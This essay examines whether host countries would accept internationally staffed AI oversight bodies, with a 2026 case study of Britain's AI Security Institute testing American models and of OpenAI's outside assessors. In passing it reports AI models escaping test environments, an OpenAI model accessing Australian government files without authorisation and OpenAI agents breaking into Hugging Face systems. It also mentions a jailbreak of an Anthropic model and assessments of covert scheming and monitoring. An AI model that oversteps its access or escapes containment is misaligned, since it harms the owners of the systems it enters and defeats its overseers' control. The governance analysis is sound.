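# Acceptance of Internationally Staffed AI Oversight Bodies in the Countries Where They Work

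## What an internationally staffed AI oversight body would be, and what acceptance means

An internationally staffed AI oversight body is an organisation that inspects, tests or certifies advanced artificial intelligence in a country, using experts who mostly come from other countries. The country where it works is the host jurisdiction. The European Union also counts as a host jurisdiction because it legislates on AI for all its members. These bodies would mostly oversee "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies build these models, and governments worry that the models could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could escape their developers' control.

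As of October 2026, no internationally staffed AI oversight body has powers inside a host country. The closest existing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests American models, and the expert panels on AI of the European Union and the United Nations. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" go much further. They are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites in its member states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) dates the call for such a body to mid-2023, when academics, companies, states, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General took it up.

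Inspectors enter a data centre, ask for the logs, question the engineers and write a report. If most of them are foreigners, the host country's ministers, judges, companies and citizens may each question their right to be there, and including some nationals on the team might not satisfy them.

### Acceptance and legitimacy

Acceptance is the degree to which people or institutions in the host jurisdiction treat the body's authority as rightful. Political scientists also call this descriptive or sociological legitimacy. Researchers can study these attitudes and behaviour through surveys, court rulings or records of which inspectors were admitted to sites. Normative legitimacy is whether the body has a right to its authority, whatever anyone thinks of it. Surveys can't settle this question, which requires an argument about whether the host's lawful representatives agreed to the body, whether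 it treats similar cases alike, whether a company can contest a finding, and whether the body prevents harm that nobody else would prevent.

An oversight body can have a right to operate in a country without being accepted there, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that a host country's parliament ratifies a treaty by a large majority, that the treaty binds every member equally, and that companies can appeal against the inspectors' reports. On most theories of legitimacy, the inspectors have a right to be there. A newspaper then discovers that one of them once worked for a rival country's defence ministry, and within a month most of the public regards the whole body as a spy ring. The inspectors still have the right to be there, but they have lost public acceptance. Another inspectorate might be popular in its host country because it only ever troubles a foreign-owned data centre and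 leaves the national champion alone, in which case it is accepted but has a poor claim to deserve it.

The two are not fully independent, though. If authority rests on consent, a host's considered refusal removes the right itself. Acceptance also matters to someone who thinks that authority rests on results, because inspectors can't produce any if nobody cooperates with them. So acceptance can be part, but never all, of the case for a body's normative legitimacy.

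Compliance is weaker than acceptance. A company may hand over its logs because the fine for refusing is larger than the cost of complying, while its managers think the inspectors have no business in the building. Outsiders can't easily tell compliance from acceptance until the pressure to comply is removed. Host consent also differs from acceptance. It is the formal agreement, signed and dated, of a government, parliament or court to the body's presence and powers, and a government can give it reluctantly because the alternative was worse. Perceived imposition is the belief among people in the host jurisdiction that outsiders forced the body on them, or that it serves outsiders, and it can do damage whether or not it is true.

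### Whose acceptance counts

No single host exists to do the accepting. At least four audiences matter, and each has its own way of making trouble.

The government signs the agreement, issues the visas and decides whether to renew the mandate. Its acceptance is the easiest to observe and perhaps the least stable, since an election can reverse it. Courts decide whether the constitution lets foreigners exercise public power, whether a company must obey an order that originates with them, and whether to accept their evidence. Judges can therefore undo the government's agreement, or protect it from a later government that wants to withdraw.

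Companies have the models and records, and they employ most of the people who understand them. A company that rejects the inspectors' authority can resist without refusing them entry, by sending a lawyer to every interview and answering each question as narrowly as possible. Most designs consider the public last, and much of the time the public will not have heard of the body. Public opinion starts to matter when something goes wrong, or when a politician sees an advantage in making an issue of the inspectors' nationality.

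These four audiences can want different things from the same body, so a claim that "the country accepted the body" is nearly always a claim about one of them. Belfield expects multinational AI companies to favour common international standards, because they do not want to supply slightly different information in a dozen ways or undergo new tests in each country. A company might therefore welcome a single international inspectorate when a national court or a nationalist party would not. Conversely, a small country's government might invite foreign inspectors because it has none of its own, while the company that owns the data centre objects.

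### The staffing choices

The term "internationally staffed" covers very different arrangements. One extreme is a national regulator that hires a few foreign advisers and gives them no vote. The other is a permanent treaty organisation whose inspectors answer to a board abroad and cannot be arrested by the host country's police. Evidence that a public tolerates the advisers is weak evidence that it would accept the inspectors. Seven choices account for most of the differences between these arrangements.

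Appointment matters because people tend to assume that experts answer to whoever picked them. The host government, a board of member states or the head of an international organisation may pick them. The host and outsiders may also share the task, with either side drawing up a list and the other choosing from it.

Another choice is who employs and pays the experts. Those employed directly by the body are international civil servants, and their careers depend on it. Seconded experts are on loan from a home government, which usually keeps paying them. Secondment is quick and cheap for the body, which may be decisive when it is new and short of money. But a seconded expert will return to a ministry that decides on their next promotion, so a host country that distrusts the ministry has a reason to distrust the expert. An AI expert could also be on leave from a company, in which case the host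 might worry about the influence of a commercial competitor rather than a foreign state.

People who speak of a mixed body usually have in mind its share of nationals. Nationals know the language and the law, they remain when the foreigners go home, and their presence makes it harder to describe the body as an occupation. They are also exposed to pressure in ways that foreigners are not, because their families live in the country, their next job is probably there, and in a small AI industry that job may be with the company under inspection.

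Who controls a panel depends on its voting rule as well as on how many of its members are foreign. On a panel of three nationals and two foreigners that decides by simple majority, the nationals can decide everything among themselves, and the foreigners are in effect advisers. If any majority must also include at least one foreigner, the two foreigners can together block any decision, even though they are still a minority. This arrangement is a foreign decisive vote. The nationals can block the foreigners too, so the two groups share control.

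The host may also keep a right to refuse named individuals or whole nationalities. The security case for such a veto is strong for AI, because an inspector who sees a company's training methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could take away information of great commercial and military value. But a host with something to hide can use the veto to turn away the best inspectors and claim it is being cautious. Designers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of refusals, or by allowing them only before an inspector takes up the post, so that nobody loses a job over an unwelcome finding.

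Immunity protects staff from lawsuits and prosecution in the host country's courts, usually for what they do in their official role. Without it, a government could arrest staff over an embarrassing report. But citizens also see, correctly, that these foreigners have power over local companies and do not answer to local judges. Acceptance then depends a lot on whether the organisation will waive immunity when a staff member has done wrong, for instance by leaking a trade secret.

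Finally, the mandate may be fixed-term or open-ended. A fixed term gives the host government leverage and makes consent easier, because the government can agree to five years of oversight that it would never accept permanently. But it also lets people under investigation wait for the mandate to expire.

The nationality of the staff is separate from the source of the rules they apply. Local officials may enforce a standard written by an international organisation, and foreign experts may enforce purely national law at the host country's request. People who complain of imposition may object to the rules or to the staff who enforce them, and adding host-country nationals addresses only the objection to the staff.

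### What the proposals provide for

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed scheme for oversight without sending foreign inspectors into companies. The paper argues for international regulation, and proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. The organisation would agree minimum standards with those regulators, and each state would then write them into law, for example by requiring licences for models above a certain amount of training computation, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about a thousand specialised chips. The organisation would assess whether the law matched the standards and whether the state could enforce it. The paper cites the precedent of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that rates countries'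 controls on money laundering and puts those with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list.

Under this plan, American officials would visit American laboratories. Trager and colleagues think some states would treat international monitoring as a chance to learn what the most advanced firms in rival countries can do, and that using domestic regulators eases this security concern. They add that letting states choose their own regulatory mechanism would preserve national sovereignty.

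Foreign staff would come only where a state asks for them. Trager and colleagues think many smaller or poorer countries could not manage a full regulatory agency, so the organisation would offer to monitor firms on the state's behalf and to second experts who help build a national regulator. The home state would keep control of penalties. This is a favourable starting point for acceptance by the government, which has invited the foreign staff, can presumably send them away, and keeps the power to punish. There is less reason to expect acceptance from the firms, which did not invite them.

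A state's decision to invite the organisation in would not be entirely voluntary, either. Certified states would bar imports from uncertified states of products whose supply chains include AI, and might also refuse to sell them AI chips. Trager and colleagues expect some countries to delegate monitoring so that they can enter the international market sooner. A minister who signs for that reason has consented, but an opposition politician could reasonably say that the country had no choice. To keep the organisation from looking like an instrument of the leading AI powers, Trager and colleagues would give board seats to states without frontier companies and to technical and civil society representatives. They would also consider reserving seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's board does for the most advanced nuclear states. Reserving those seats might win over the United States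 and China but make the organisation less acceptable to other countries.

Belfield's International AI Agency would deal more directly with companies than the body in Trager and colleagues' plan, though he describes the difference as a spectrum. It would monitor projects, meaning particular firms and computing facilities, and might inspect them itself. Inspection would come last. First, national AI safety institutes would test models and learn to work together. Governments would then agree on safeguards at international summits. Monitoring would begin with published documents and remote cryptographic checks that show whether a chip is in use without revealing what it computes. Trial audits of data centres would follow, and the agency's auditors would enter if the participating state let them.

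Two parts of the plan affect staff. The first is the exchange of personnel between national institutes, which Britain and the United States had already agreed to explore. The host's own experts would then have worked with the first foreign auditor before the auditor arrived, which seems better than starting with a stranger. The second is remote monitoring, which reduces the need for foreign staff on site, though some hosts may find constant remote observation worse than an annual visit.

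Belfield cites the IAEA as evidence that states will grow used to such oversight. The agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. They have since become extensive and intrusive, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency. That figure counts the governments that have joined, but doesn't measure what their courts or publics think of inspectors. Membership of the AI version would be an even poorer guide to willingness, because Belfield proposes to encourage states to join by giving only those with a certified regime access to advanced chips.

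*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of what inspectors would do once inside. It examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, three of which require people on site. At a data centre, inspectors would match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. At a chip factory, they would estimate output from the floor area or the number of lithography machines, and examine sample chips partway through production. At an AI developer, they would review code, check that the company had run the safety tests it promised, and interview key staff about their concerns. An agreement could also provide for inspectors stationed permanently at a facility, or for challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when someone suspects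 a breach.

Wasil and colleagues write that on-site methods "may be seen as intrusive" and could raise concerns about privacy and sovereignty. They expect a country's willingness to accept such methods to depend on how much it distrusts the other parties and how worried it is about AI. They propose partial access, enough to establish that no forbidden training run is under way but not enough to show what the company is working on. They say little about staff except that inspectors may be "national or international" and that those who visit developers will need specialised knowledge of AI. They leave to later research how nations should share power in the agency, what the agency may do and how it should handle disputes. It is therefore unclear who would appoint the inspectors and whether a host country could turn one away, and a government would probably want to know both before it let anyone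 interview a laboratory's engineers.

The most recent proposal is more limited. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter after several incidents in which AI models had broken out of poorly isolated test environments and into outside systems. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international body to set standards for containment (the barriers that keep a model from reaching other systems) and keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to cut frontier models off from external networks at first, under independent oversight, and they argue that voluntary commitments by companies are not enough. Riehl (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*,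 quotes the University of Toronto computer scientist David Lie as saying that the signatories drafted the letter after talks across the AI and security communities.

The proposed body would be closer to an incident registry than a regulator. Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), which counts 406 signatures, notes that the letter by itself gives nobody legal authority over companies, and that the signatories want governments and experts in AI and cybersecurity to help develop the body. Reporting would be compulsory under their plan, but a government would have to impose that requirement. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who signed, compared the idea to the study of air accidents, from which the whole industry learns, and said that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same rules. Such an arrangement would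 limit a host country's sovereignty very little. CNA, Riehl and Arab 48 all describe the body's tasks, but none mentions who would work there. Staffing may not matter much for a registry, but it would matter once someone had to visit a company to check its account of an incident.

Governments were already divided over whether they needed such a body. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" that, according to Riehl, would regulate the testing and release of models and include incident reporting. Arab 48 adds that he discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts in September. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days before the letter that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and he attributes the incidents mainly to bad engineering.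 None of these positions is about the inspectors' nationality. A host that thinks its own law is adequate, or that the danger is exaggerated, will find an international inspectorate unnecessary whoever staffs it.

### Who inspects in arms control

Foreigners have long entered sensitive sites under arms control agreements, and two short analyses from an April 2026 research sprint at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre apply that experience to AI. Both use the centre's database of 99 verification mechanisms from agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted the mechanisms by the number of parties to the agreement and by who did the inspecting. The inspectors could come from the parties themselves, a body the treaty set up, or an existing outside organisation.

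| Type of agreement | Parties' own inspectors | Treaty body or outside body | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%), of which treaty body 10 (26%) and outside body 8 (21%) | 38 |

Chennery and colleagues give the multilateral results as percentages, and the counts can be calculated from the total of 99 mechanisms. They count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, count 33 for the same mechanisms. The discrepancy is unexplained, but it does not affect the shares because both teams calculate them per mechanism, which also means that a treaty with many inspection provisions is counted many times.

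Two states seem to prefer to inspect each other, while larger groups more often give the job to an institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain this partly by logistics, since hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to coordinate, and partly by credibility, since a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. The logistical explanation fits the numbers well. The credibility explanation may be right, but it cannot be tested by counting who inspects, because the database records what states negotiated, not how anyone in the host country received the inspectors.

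The parties' own inspectors are also foreigners in the country they visit. When the United States and the Soviet Union posted inspectors outside each other's missile plants, each tolerated officials of its main adversary, who were far from neutral, but the arrangement was reciprocal. If reciprocity is why they did so, the arrangement will be hard to reproduce in AI, because most countries have no frontier laboratory to open in return.

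Institutional inspectors have tended to get the more confrontational work. Chennery and colleagues found that they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, a small sample, although they account for 21% of all mechanisms. The study also found that institutional inspectors had access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors looked more closely at particular items. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that unusual patterns in computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Inspectors might then avoid the charge of acting for the accuser, though a host could still object to whoever set the trigger.

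Chennery and colleagues would begin with oversight between governments and laboratories under bilateral agreements, and prepare a multilateral inspectorate for the long term. Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead argue that a multilateral AI treaty would need a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs international civil servants. They set aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to one. The database cannot be used to answer that question because it contains only agreements that states reached, not inspectorates that a host refused outright.

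### Pay and scarce expertise

An AI inspectorate would have trouble finding staff of any nationality. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at the frontier may earn $500,000 to $3 million. On these rough figures, the engineers earn about 4 to 37 times as much as the inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates recruit from fields where private employers offer fewer alternatives. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses experienced people as a result.

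The knowledge is expensive, and it is also concentrated in a few companies. Belfield thinks that international oversight could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Having so few to watch makes a regulator's work easier, but it also means that few people anywhere have trained a frontier model, and that most of them have worked for one of those companies. A country that hosts a large data centre but no leading developer may have hardly any citizens with this experience. If it insisted on a national majority in the inspection team, it would have to leave posts empty or fill them with people whom the company's engineers could easily outwit. In practice, many host countries would therefore have to accept foreign experts or make do with very little expertise.

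The United States, by contrast, has the experts to staff its own regulator if it pays them, so it has the least need of foreign inspectors. It also has the most to lose from a leak. The countries most likely to accept foreign inspectors out of necessity are therefore generally not the ones that produce the most dangerous models, and an inspectorate that worked only where it was welcome might spend its time in the wrong countries.

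Higher salaries would help with recruitment but could hurt acceptance, because a foreign inspector on $500,000 a year would earn many times what a local civil servant does, and newspapers would report it. Secondment from richer governments or from the companies saves the body money but renews doubt about whom the expert works for. Splitting the work may be more promising. A host's own technicians could learn in reasonable time to match chip identifiers against a list or check for tampering, and these tasks make up much of a data centre inspection as Wasil and colleagues describe it. The scarce experts could then concentrate on the developers.

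That would limit the number of foreigners, but it would leave them with the decisions most open to dispute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a chemical weapons inspector can ask whether a forbidden substance is present, whereas an AI inspector has to ask whether a capability is dangerous. A second laboratory can confirm the chemical finding, but the AI finding depends on judgement, and a government that dislikes it can point out that the inspector is foreign.

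## British government testers and American AI models in 2026

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and its staff have since tested many of the most advanced American AI models, often before their public release. No treaty gives these employees of a foreign government a right to examine products that matter to American security. In June 2026 the US government cut off every foreigner's access to two of these models. By September it was asking companies to withhold new models from AISI specifically, but it dropped the request within weeks.

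### Testing by invitation

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. It can't force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and drawing skilled people into government for less than private companies pay. The recruitment is mildly encouraging for anyone worried about finding AI inspectors, though a national institute in a rich country may recruit more easily than a new international body.

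Companies had their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments help confirm a company's safety claims, protect it against blind spots and build trust in its safeguards. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private laboratories, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as near-final ones. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, AISI, the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

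The companies accepted the testers because they had invited them and could stop doing so. AISI did not have to persuade an American court or the American public that its role was legitimate, and until 2026 it may not have had to persuade the White House either.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two were much the same model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with extra restrictions and gave Mythos only to trusted partners. That Friday, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. A US official confirmed that the directive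 came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes the directive as the first export control to target specific AI models.

The company and the government disagree about what led to the order. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also do. Sharma's *Why US has restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that officials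 had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks added that they hoped to lift the control once the company had dealt with the problem.

On either account, the dispute was about the model's safeguards, not foreign testers. Sacks's post suggests that officials wanted the model withdrawn from everyone until Anthropic fixed it, and an export control may have been the fastest tool available. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order under which the government would vet advanced models for up to a month before release, but companies could decline to take part. The directive is therefore poor evidence that Washington objected to AISI, and better evidence of how quickly a host government can exclude people by nationality because of another concern. As worded, it covered any British citizen at AISI, including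 those who had helped to test Fable's safeguards a few weeks earlier.

Anthropic complied, but said the government should block unsafe models only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Anthropic is an American company and was objecting to its own government's actions. A foreign-staffed body that tried to stop a release would presumably face the same objection, as well as objections to its inspectors' nationality.

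### When showing a model to a foreigner is an export

If a company lets a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States, American export control law can treat this as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The law covers people as well as shipments because a government that wants to control a technology cares about who ends up with it. An engineer can learn how a sensitive device works while working in California and take the knowledge home without carrying anything through customs.

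The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the June directive as the first known time the US has used export control powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. It warns that a deemed export can occur when foreign employees or contractors use such a model directly or indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that automatically sends it requests.

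A directive like the one of 12 June would have severe consequences for an internationally staffed inspectorate. Suppose the inspectorate sends two American and four foreign inspectors to a laboratory in San Francisco. The United States has signed the agreement, issued the visas and granted the team immunity. If such a directive covers the model under inspection, the company breaks the law by showing it to any of the four foreigners. Their immunity doesn't help, because the order binds the company, not the inspectors. The two Americans can carry on, but they may be unable to share what they see with their colleagues. If the team has to vote on a report, four members will be voting on evidence that only the other two have examined, and a rule requiring the foreigners' agreement will be of little use.

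A host government could use export controls as an unlimited veto over staff. Limits on how many inspectors a host may refuse, or when, would not prevent this, because an export control can exclude whole nationalities at any time, including halfway through an embarrassing inspection.

Working from abroad would not avoid the problem. Outside testers often use an API, the connection that lets other software send requests to a model, and Greenberg Traurig notes that companies may have to control that access too. Belfield's remote checks on chips might be less affected, since nobody has to use the model to carry them out. Anthropic made no attempt to sort its users by nationality, but an inspectorate would be easier to sort because it could give the company a short list of names and passports. That list would also make it easy to keep the Americans and exclude everyone else.

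A treaty could remove most of this risk by requiring each host to license the inspectors in advance. The United States already has special laws for foreign chemical and nuclear inspectors. Without such a provision, a host could let the body in and still legally prevent most of its staff from seeing anything.

### The September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it came out.

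Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Mint, citing Politico, says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. It is less certain that the request explains the missing Mythos model. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that it does, while Mint says only that Anthropic "appears" to have followed the request. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. British officials who spoke to the Financial Times in early September saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. If they are right, the companies are at least partly responsible.

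A senior US official gave Politico two reasons. The White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received the models, and the developers were "American companies". The security reason is the better one. A model that is good at finding software flaws can show its first users which systems are open to attack, and a government might reasonably want to fix its own before even a close ally learns about the flaws. This justifies a delay, but not a permanent exclusion. The companies' nationality will not change after the review, so anyone who relies on that reason could refuse access indefinitely.

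The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Fable and Astra before their release, unless American reviewers had finished reviewing both models first. Bloomberg called the request a change of policy.

Trump's objection was much broader. He dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme". Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was in New York that week for the UN General Assembly, promoting AISI for a leading role in AI regulation and safety. He told business leaders that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump was talking about regulation, not AISI's tests, but Burnham had linked the two by offering a testing laboratory as a leader in regulation. An American who distrusts foreign rules could then see each voluntary test as preparation for compulsory ones. This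 may have harmed AISI's standing in Washington, but it can't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did so three weeks before the speech.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. Events that week supported the first claim. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Australia had not built the model and had no say in how OpenAI tested it. A foreign government clearly has an interest in knowing what American models can do. That interest does not by itself show that its own officials should test them before release, since the Americans could run the tests and share the results. Britain's case for doing its own testing depends on AISI being good at the work and on other governments having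 some reason not to rely entirely on American reviewers.

### Access restored

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, the Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought together ministers and technology executives.

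Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest generation of models, but he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In the same speech he was due to argue that Britain should develop more technology of its own to have a greater say. No staffing rule would remove AISI's dependence on others' technology. Even if it recruited half its testers in California, companies and a government could still withhold the next model.

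AISI was also careful in describing its role. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a post published on the day of Narayan's speech, states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on frontier developers. It also mentions the institute's work with its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Whether or not it was written with Washington in mind, the post describes a more modest role than the one Burnham had advertised in New York.

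The access lasted at least until the end of the year. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyberattack test, which simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable research. AISI had taken five months to design, build and secure the test. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and succeeded the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, according to OpenAI, the institute had worked with a pre-release version of the model.

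AISI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. So within weeks of the White House dropping its request, OpenAI was letting British government staff use a more dangerous version of its model than ordinary customers could buy. OpenAI showed considerable trust in AISI, and the White House at least did not prevent the access. The December results cover only OpenAI's models. AISI said it would test other companies' models too, but the results don't show that Anthropic had resumed sharing its most powerful ones.

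An American official might still be uneasy about the tests, because findings about an American company's model were informing a British campaign for the kind of agreement that Trump had rejected. On 30 November, after AISI had given him its findings, Burnham called for a clear line to keep AI under human control. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and said he hoped for a global agreement.

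### How far AISI resembles an international body

AISI works for one foreign government. It does not appear to publish a breakdown of its staff by nationality or security clearance, and the reports on the September request in Mint, Business Standard and ITPro don't discuss who the individual testers were. We therefore can't tell from this case whether a different mix of nationalities would have reassured the White House.

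The two American measures differed in whom they covered. The June directive, as Anthropic describes it, depended on a person's citizenship, so its wording would not have covered an American working for AISI. The September request depended on the employer, so it would have covered even an all-American team employed by AISI. Adding host-country nationals to an oversight body therefore helps with objections to the staff's citizenship, but does much less when the objection is that a foreign government will receive the findings.

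An international inspectorate could be harder for the United States to accept than AISI in some ways and easier in others. The White House intervened even though Britain is a close ally, AISI has no powers over American companies, and the companies had agreed to the tests. It would presumably be more alarmed by a body that could demand access and whose staff included citizens of rival countries. But the United States has no vote in AISI and no say in its appointments. An international body could offer both, and could give its reports to every member at the same time, so that no foreign government learned of an American weakness first.

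I think the first argument is stronger for the Trump administration, because the president objected to worldwide regulation itself rather than to how it would be organised. A different administration might care more about votes and appointments.

Accountability is another difference. AISI answers to British ministers and to Parliament. Even so, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July, waited almost two months for a reply, and was then offered a date when its members would be away. A British committee chair can at least expect an answer to such a letter. No member of the US Congress has the same standing, although the models are American. An international body would need a procedure for the host country's legislators to question it. Otherwise, they would have reason to say that it answered only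 to foreigners.

### OpenAI's four outside assessors

A company may also restrict outside testers whose nationality is not in dispute. OpenAI had long placed conditions on outside evaluators. When the American research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

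In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, which quotes the terms at length. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

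| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two published reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
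| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; about eight more weeks intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessment team and can choose which employees the team speaks to. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

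Nationality does not seem to be a condition of access. Neither Mother Jones nor ITPro mentions such a rule, and the Apollo terms that Mowshowitz quotes do not include one. This gives foreign assessors limited reassurance, because a company that approves individuals can reject someone over their passport without having a written policy, and a government directive like the one in June would override the agreement.

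The critics' main complaint is that OpenAI gave much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees matter, she said, because they tell outsiders what they are missing. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, argued that auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not "hired to do a specific job". According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings was that the three had improperly shared information during outside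 work on safety. If so, the remaining employees may be cautious even with the assessors OpenAI has approved.

In its defence, OpenAI says nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned. The company added that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list and had a way to seek official statements about things they heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

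Some of these limits are easy to justify. A first attempt needs a manageable scope, and a company should probably check the background of anyone who will work near its unreleased models. The restrictions on interviews are harder to defend. OpenAI can already ask for confidential material to be removed from a report before publication, so choosing the interviewees adds little protection against public leaks and mainly affects what the assessors find out. Mowshowitz thinks well of the four organisations and is glad the work is happening, but he points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

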